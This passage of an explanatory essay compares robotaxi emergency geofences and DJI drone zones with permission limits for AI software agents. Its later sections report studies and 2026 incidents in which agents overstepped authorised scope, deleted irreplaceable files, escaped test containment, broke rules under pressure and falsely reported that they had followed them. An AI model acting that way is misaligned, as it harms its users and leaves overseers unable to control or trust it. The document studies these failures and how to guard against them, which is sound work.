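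In the December power cut, the telephone rule would probably have helped more than a geofence. One dispatcher waited 53 minutes, more than a hundred times as long as the new limit allows. A geofence would have kept more cars from entering the dark streets, but telling a car to leave does little good if it has stopped because it can't handle the next junction.

The 30-second limit is also hardest to meet during a city-wide failure, when it matters most. A company may need only a few people to answer calls on a normal night, but after such a failure an officer beside every stranded car can call. The limit still applies then, so the company has to keep staff in reserve or be able to find extra staff quickly.

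### Sanctions and the evidence for them

If a car ignores a zone, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit. Its testing rules allow it to reduce the number of cars in an area, limit where and when they operate, or require a person on board. It normally gives 15 days' written notice before a suspension, but must act immediately against an imminent hazard. The company can demand a hearing.

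These intermediate sanctions are an improvement. In 2023 the DMV could either take Cruise off the road or ask it to make changes voluntarily. Now it could, for example, bar a company's cars from one district at night until the company fixes the problem there.

Police officers can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Under the regulation, this power begins on 1 July 2026, although the Assembly's paper gives the date as January. A notice has no specified penalty, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do with one. A human driver would face a fine and could lose their licence after enough violations. In July a San Francisco supervisor called for legislation to fine companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency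 response* (2026).

The statute also has a gap in how it enforces the geofencing duty. The DMV may not renew a permit or let a company expand unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on the telephone line, the voice device and the override, but this condition doesn't cover the later part of the section that contains the geofencing duty. The DMV has partly closed the gap by requiring companies to certify compliance with the two-minute duty when they apply for a driverless testing permit.

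To apply sanctions fairly, the DMV needs to know what the cars did. Companies must now report every month on cars that got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to drive or retrieve them. For each stop, companies must give the location, time and duration, and state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. They don't have to report whether the car was in an avoidance area. The DMV could work that out by matching the coordinates against the officials' messages, but a car that drove through a closed area without getting stuck wouldn't appear in these reports.

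### Fireworks and Fleet Week

As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published account of an official sending an emergency message under the new law. The set-up period may partly explain this, since a fire department that gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August for the information it needed. The geofences San Francisco has used for planned events do give some idea of how zones work on a crowded street.

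The first such event came three days after the emergency rules took effect, when more than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. The organisers had a geofence in place, but several driverless cars still stalled in traffic lanes. City shuttle buses got stuck in the same congestion, and some cars reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks couldn't get through either, so some of the cars took three to four hours to remove.

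A geofence can keep cars out of a closed area, but it doesn't make them better at driving in the traffic around it. If the closure pushes crowds and cars into the next few streets, the worst place for a driverless car may be just outside the boundary. In his letter to the state after the fireworks, Lurie asked for different remedies. He wanted companies to keep disabled cars from blocking lanes, adjust their routes and service during emergencies, share live data with the city and prove in tests that their cars can handle large events.

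For Fleet Week in October, the city's transport agency announced a larger restriction, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on three days. It covers the northern waterfront and stretches of several streets leading there, including Van Ness Avenue. Robotaxis also may not serve any part of the Presidio, a large park nearby. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that officials based the limits on "lessons learned" from the July congestion. Including the approach streets makes sense for the same reason that an owner draws a no-go zone slightly larger than the rug it protects.

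Taxis and services such as Uber may still enter, so a robotaxi passenger could have to get out at the boundary and walk when an ordinary taxi would have taken them to the door. The agency wanted to avoid congestion and protect pedestrians. Ordinary taxis also take up road space, so the different treatment is easier to justify by what happened in July than by congestion in general.

### Who should have the power to close a street?

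Some cities want much more than a temporary power. Waymo launched in San Diego in September 2026 with the approval of the state's Public Utilities Commission, over a formal protest from the city's transit system. The city council then passed a resolution asking the state for more local control, as KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports. The council also urged robotaxi companies to avoid bike lanes and pedestrian paths, and asked the airport authority to ban driverless vehicles from the airport. Councilmember Marni von Wilpert objected that local officials never got to decide whether the service should operate in the city.

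An emergency message doesn't resolve that objection, because it lets a San Diego dispatcher close a street for an hour but gives the council no say over the rest of the time. Waymo's policy manager, Adam Lane, called the resolution premature. He defended the company's safety record and pointed out that Waymo had trained nearly 300 of the city's first responders and tested at the airport for three months.

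A reasonable argument for keeping permanent zones at state level is that a robotaxi trip can cross several towns, and a company would struggle if each drew its own map. But local officials know which streets ambulances use, and they deal with the consequences when a car blocks one. As a compromise, the state could set the form and limits of permanent zones, and cities could choose the places.

After the rules took effect, San Francisco's first responders were still raising concerns in July about driverless cars that blocked emergency routes and delayed their response. On 8 July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, described a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and urgently called on companies to fix it. Later that month Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that, according to its supporters, would set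 nationwide standards to keep the cars from obstructing emergency operations, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports.

A legal analysis on the site Inside Global Tech suggests that federal rules on vehicle design could override California's requirements for a voice device and for a light showing that the car is driving itself. The geofencing power seems less likely to be overridden, because it concerns where a car may drive rather than how it is designed. But it would be less useful without the voice device, since a firefighter beside a stuck car would first have to find a telephone number.

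### Drones that refused to enter

DJI's enforced zones worked much like a virtual border in the home, except that the manufacturer drew them. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted areas. Fortune (2015) explained that the app warned the pilot near a restricted area and the drone stopped at the boundary. DJI was then working with AirMap, a mapping company, to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events. A drone had crashed into the stands at that year's US Open tennis tournament.

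DJI says the system began in 2013, while EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S* dates it to 2015, after a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn. Both dates may be right in a sense, because Fortune's article describes a mandatory update to an existing system, due in the United States and Europe in December 2015.

Although no law required it to, DJI offered the zones as a safety feature, mainly to stop pilots from accidentally entering the airspace around airports, prisons and government buildings. The zones were well suited to this, because a tourist who doesn't know about the airport behind the hill can't fly into its approach path if the drone is programmed to stay out.

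But an enforced zone stops a firefighter's drone as well as a tourist's, so DJI let pilots with permission apply to unlock a zone. Unlocking keeps the protection against accidents but delays pilots who have a good reason to enter. Suppose a rescue team wants to search for a missing person beside an airport, and air traffic control has already agreed. If the unlock takes 20 minutes, or needs an internet connection that the team doesn't have, the search starts late.

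California's directive largely avoids this problem because it applies only to driverless vehicles, so ambulances and fire engines need no exemption. The closest equivalent is a resident without a car who wants a robotaxi to pick them up during a wildfire. The statute has no exception for that trip, so the official who sends the directive has to consider such residents when choosing the boundary.

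### From refusal to warning

DJI switched to warnings in the United Kingdom, Belgium, Germany, France and some other European countries from January 2024, and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. The United States followed on 13 January 2025, and the remaining EU countries were due to follow the same month. DJI's American apps now show official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and former no-fly zones appear as "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). The law did not change, so pilots still need the FAA's authorisation to fly there.

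DJI gives three reasons. There were few formal rules for drones when it introduced the zones, but aviation authorities now publish their own maps and enforce them. Remote ID, a system that lets authorities identify drones in flight, makes offenders easier to catch. And regulators hold the pilot responsible for the flight, so the pilot should have control.

The timing of the American change made people suspicious. It came during the Los Angeles wildfires, when drones were interfering with firefighting, and while a possible ban on DJI was under discussion, as PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) notes. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* calls it unclear whether American import restrictions had made the company less willing to help secure American airspace. That is less likely to have been the main motive,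 because DJI had started making the change in Europe a year earlier, in countries whose official maps met the technical standards.

DJI's first reason supports only one of the two changes the company made at once. Better official maps justify replacing DJI's own map with the FAA's, but they don't explain why DJI also stopped blocking its drones from entering the zones. It could have blocked them from entering the FAA's zones just as it had with its own.

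The case for the second change therefore depends on Remote ID and on how much lockouts hinder people who have permission to fly. Remote ID can deter a pilot who knows the rules and is tempted to break them. It does less to stop a beginner who dismisses the warning without reading it, because the drone may already be in an aircraft's path by the time the authorities identify it. A warning does suit professional pilots, who no longer need approval from a manufacturer as well as the FAA.

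Critics focus on how easy it has become to do something dangerous. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* cites military bases, airports and the White House, as well as a collision over the Los Angeles fires between a DJI drone and a "Super Scooper" water-dropping aircraft. The collision shows what a stray drone can do, but it happened before DJI's change took effect in the United States. If anything, it shows that the older system didn't keep every drone out.

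To test whether warnings work as well as enforced zones, researchers would need to compare incursions per flight before and after the change. DJI's announcement gives no such figures, although the company already had a year of experience in Belgium, Germany and France. Because the change reached European countries at different times, researchers could also compare countries. If incursions by DJI drones rose in Belgium in early 2024 but stayed level in Estonia until June, the change would be the likely cause. Without that evidence, it seems safer to assume that enforced zones prevent more accidental incursions than warnings do.

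A manufacturer could also keep refusal as the default near airports and active wildfires, but give emergency services an unlock that they arrange in advance and that works without a connection. California's 30-day preparation is similar in that officials and companies exchange details before anyone needs them.

### Who pays for a badly drawn zone

| | California's emergency zones | DJI's enforced zones | DJI's warning zones in the US |
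|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws them | Police, firefighters, dispatchers and other emergency officials | DJI, partly from official restrictions | The FAA |
| Who enforces them | The company directs its cars, and the DMV can restrict its permit | The drone's software | The authorities, after identifying the pilot |
| How fast they change | The company must instruct its cars within two minutes | When new data reaches the drone | When new FAA data reaches the app |
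| Who pays if a zone is too large | Passengers, and residents who can't get a ride | Pilots with permission, including rescuers | Mostly nobody, since pilots can dismiss a mistaken warning |
| Who pays if a zone is too small or fails | People waiting for help | People in aircraft and on the ground | People in aircraft and on the ground |

The people who draw these zones seldom bear the consequences of their mistakes. A homeowner who bans too much of the floor waits longer for the box, and so has a reason to redraw the line. A dispatcher loses nothing by closing ten blocks instead of two, but closing too few might lead to a death, so dispatchers will tend to draw large zones.

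That is often the right choice, but the delay grows quickly with the size of the zone. Doubling the radius of a circular zone makes its area four times as large. Suppose a small zone adds four minutes to each of 30 robotaxi trips, for a total delay of two hours. If trips are evenly spread, the larger zone affects 120 of them and causes eight hours of delay. That is reasonable if it keeps the street clear at a serious fire, but hard to justify if the fire is out after ten minutes and nobody remembers to reopen the area.

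The statute deals with this through the time limit. Each message must include an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the closure ends after that time unless an official extends it. The statute has no similar test for the size of the zone, and provides no compensation for passengers who miss flights because of the closure.

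## Do no-go zones and slack work for software agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a shell (a program that runs typed commands), so that it can do jobs on a computer by itself. Its no-go zone consists of folders it must not change, accounts it must not use, commands it must not run or network addresses it must not contact.

Software agents cause much the same kind of side effects as those in a room with a rug. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two files are junk, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup.

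Suppose an owner asks an agent to free 10 gigabytes on a laptop. Deleting temporary files frees 9 gigabytes, and the quickest way to free the last one is to delete a folder of old photographs, which play the same role here as the rug.

### Limits in the instructions and limits in the system

The owner can write "leave the photographs alone" in the agent's instructions. The model usually follows such an instruction, but nothing stops it if it doesn't. The surrounding software can instead block any command that would change the photo folder. A virtual border on a robot's map is closer to this software block, because the route planner steers around the closed cells.

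Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, that written instructions affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. To change what the program allows, the user has to set permission rules.

### How Claude Code handles a request

A *deny* rule blocks an action, an *ask* rule requires the user's approval, and an *allow* rule lets the action run without approval. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. The table shows the result for four invented requests.

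| Request | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | Allow test commands | Runs |
| Delete a temporary file | Ask before any deletion; allow deleting temporary files | Goes to the user |
| List the files in cloud storage | Deny all cloud commands; allow listing files | Refused |
| Install a new program | None | Goes to the user in Manual mode |

A narrow permission therefore can't make an exception to a broad ban. An owner who denies all cloud commands and later wants the agent to list files has to rewrite the ban.

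In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model reviews doubtful actions in place of the user. When it blocks one, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026 and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

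Rules about shell commands are weak because they match a command's text, not its effect. The documentation warns that denying a command isn't a security boundary around the program it starts. A sandbox sets a firmer limit because the operating system restricts what a running command can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that, by default, sandboxed commands can change files only in the folder where the agent is working, and the user has to approve each new web domain. If the photographs are in another folder, no sandboxed command can delete them, even one that does more than its name suggests.

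The default sandbox still lets commands read nearly everything on the computer, including files that hold login details, much as a household robot kept out of the bedroom could still film it from the hall. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's own file tools need separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs without it, so an owner who misses the warning may not know that the no-go zone is missing. A setting can make the program refuse to start instead.

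### How often agents break limits

Stating a limit helps a great deal when the agent can do its job without crossing it. Qu and colleagues wrote 500 harmless tasks that an agent could finish without exceeding its authority, and recorded about 7,500 runs with no permission check to block the agent. In the paired comparison, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what the user had authorised, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that passage.

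The program around the model also made a large difference to how often agents overstepped. Three products that let the agent continue without asking had rates of 5.4% to 27.7%, while OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another.

Agents break stated limits more often when the limit blocks the task. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks whose goal lay outside the area the client had authorised. The right response was to stop and report failure. Depending on the model, agents stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Caldwell and colleagues treat the violation rates as an upper bound because real jobs often also have a permitted route.

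More capable models weren't necessarily worse at respecting limits. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 percentage points more of the tasks than Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits, and it respected limits 35.6 percentage points more often when they were set.

It also matters where the agent finds the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) simulates seven organisations with staff lists, internal documents and work tools. In each of its 97 scenarios, a user gives the agent a job it can't finish without breaking a rule, then leaves. For example, the agent has to make a payment that needs two signatures but has only one. In some runs the user stated the rule, while in others it appeared only in a document the agent had to consult. In half of these runs the researchers also pressed the agent to finish, with instructions at the start and up to six reminders. The table shows how often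 12 openly available models broke the rule.

| Where the rule appears | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had nearly always read the rules they broke. Under pressure, 98.3% of violations of document rules came from runs in which the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of this kind, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning.

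The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without pressure, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. *Unfinished-Bench* didn't include the leading commercial models, but *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested some on a set of simulated economic tasks. Rule violations there ranged from 2.7% for GLM-5 to 54.6% for a small, older model, with GPT-5.4 at 3.5%.

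An owner should therefore put an important limit in the request itself rather than rely on a handbook that the agent will come across. Even the best of these rates is too high when the limit protects something irreplaceable, so the photographs need an enforced limit. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of relevant jobs has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 of them, if the jobs are independent.

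### The incidents of 2026

Enforced limits can also fail, often because someone set them up wrongly. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that all three traced the incidents to misconfigured test environments with a live internet connection.

OpenAI's agents, by contrast, worked around restrictions meant to contain them. In July, about 700 of them took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them. In June, one of its agents had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service while researching health spending. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, according to Mint's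 *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*.

A breach can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic searched 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, because the first search had relied on an AI agent and missed some records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

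OpenAI then dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably kept to the scope of its tasks or sought authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". At least in this case, OpenAI was treating respect for limits as a condition of release.

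### What approval prompts cost

An ask rule uses up the owner's attention, though it seems a sensible compromise between allowing an action and banning it. If Claude Code asks about every command, its user can't start a long job and walk away. Users also stop reading the prompts. They approve 97% of them, by Anthropic's count, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval.

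Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous one. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one routine prompt in each session with one asking to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

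Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The automated reviewer did slightly worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in earlier tests it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

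Asking a person to approve an agent's actions more often can make the agent less safe, because reviewers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of a tiring reviewer, without testing people. Anthropic's figures illustrate how this could happen. A tired reviewer who sees every dangerous command stops 5% of them. If a filter showed a fresh reviewer only a third of the dangerous commands, that reviewer would stop 17% of those, or 5.7% of the total.

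A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that gaps in the user's review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

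A permission can also be broader than the user remembers. The technology reviewer Matt Robb found that Meta's agent Muse had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his address for the pickup. He had expected it to ask first, but he had chosen "Always" when it requested permission.

Standing rules might solve the problem, because the user decides once, in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

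The group that wrote its own rules had the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that approved each action individually and 14.5 points fewer than the group with the automated reviewer. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but writing the rules took time, so this approach did not reliably save time overall. All three groups still completed most of the actions the job required.

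Most of the rules didn't settle anything, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Earlier evidence suggested that people feel more in control of a home robot when they write its rules, but Yan's results show that such a feeling could be misleading. Only "never" creates a no-go zone. (The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate why people with their own rules approved more.)

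Agents seem to lose only a modest amount of completed work when software does the reviewing. In Anthropic's tests, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about two in a session of 500, and each block usually led to one retry. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review than those who don't, but these customers chose the mode themselves and may have been more active anyway.

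Owners can reduce the number of prompts by making mistakes easy to undo. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without a review, because programmers keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests extending such checkpoints to other kinds of action. Checkpoints and backups are environment shaping for software. Backing up the photographs protects them as a sheet protects the rug, but a backup cannot recall an email or a payment.

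### What slack would mean for an agent

For a robot, slack is usually measured in minutes. A software agent could fall short of its task in several ways, so its owner could grant slack in several forms. The table applies these forms to the laptop.

| Allowance | What the owner permits | How the agent can spare the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Finish later | 40 extra minutes | Compress some large video files |
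| Spend more | $2 | Move files to rented storage |
| Deliver a partial result | 1 gigabyte less | Stop after freeing 9 gigabytes |
| Stop and ask | One interruption | Ask which other files can go |

The incidents of 2026 suggest that such an allowance could be useful. According to ITPro, OpenAI and Anthropic in their reports partly blamed tasks that were too difficult or even impossible, which drove the agents to "cheat". An agent that is allowed to report failure has an acceptable way to end such a task.

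No one appears to have published a test of whether a software agent causes fewer side effects when given a measured allowance of time, money or unfinished work. The closest evidence comes from experiments on quitting. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave agents an explicit option to quit risky or ambiguous tasks, and found that safety improved substantially with little loss of helpfulness. Quitting is a crude form of slack because it abandons the rest of the job, and the paper recommends adding options such as asking for clarification.

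*Unfinished-Bench* provides indirect evidence about slack. Its instruction not to leave the job unfinished amounts to a slack of zero. Together with the reminders, that instruction made agents break rules more often. Half of the additional violations came before any reminder, when the agent had only the opening instructions. This shows that ruling out a partial result does harm, but not that permitting one would help, because agents in the runs without pressure weren't told that a partial result was acceptable either.

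Researchers could test that with the same scenarios by telling some agents that they may leave up to 5% of the items undone if they list them, and telling others nothing. They would also need to check that the first group doesn't simply do less work. *Unfinished-Bench* includes versions of each task with no rule to break, which would reveal agents that stop too early.

Slack would be harder to enforce for a language model than for the planners described earlier. A lexicographic planner uses its allowance to reduce damage because that is its second objective. An ordinary agent has no second objective, so the allowance is just another instruction. The surrounding software can stop the agent after 40 minutes or $2, but it can't make the agent use that time or money to spare the photographs. A tight limit on either, with no permission to fall short of the goal, might make the agent more likely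 to delete the photographs.

A partial result is also useful only if the owner learns what is missing. Lee and colleagues examined the final reports after 178 violations that occurred only under pressure. In 60 cases, the agent claimed to have followed the rule. An owner who allows unfinished work should therefore compare the agent's report with a log that the surrounding software keeps and the agent can't edit.
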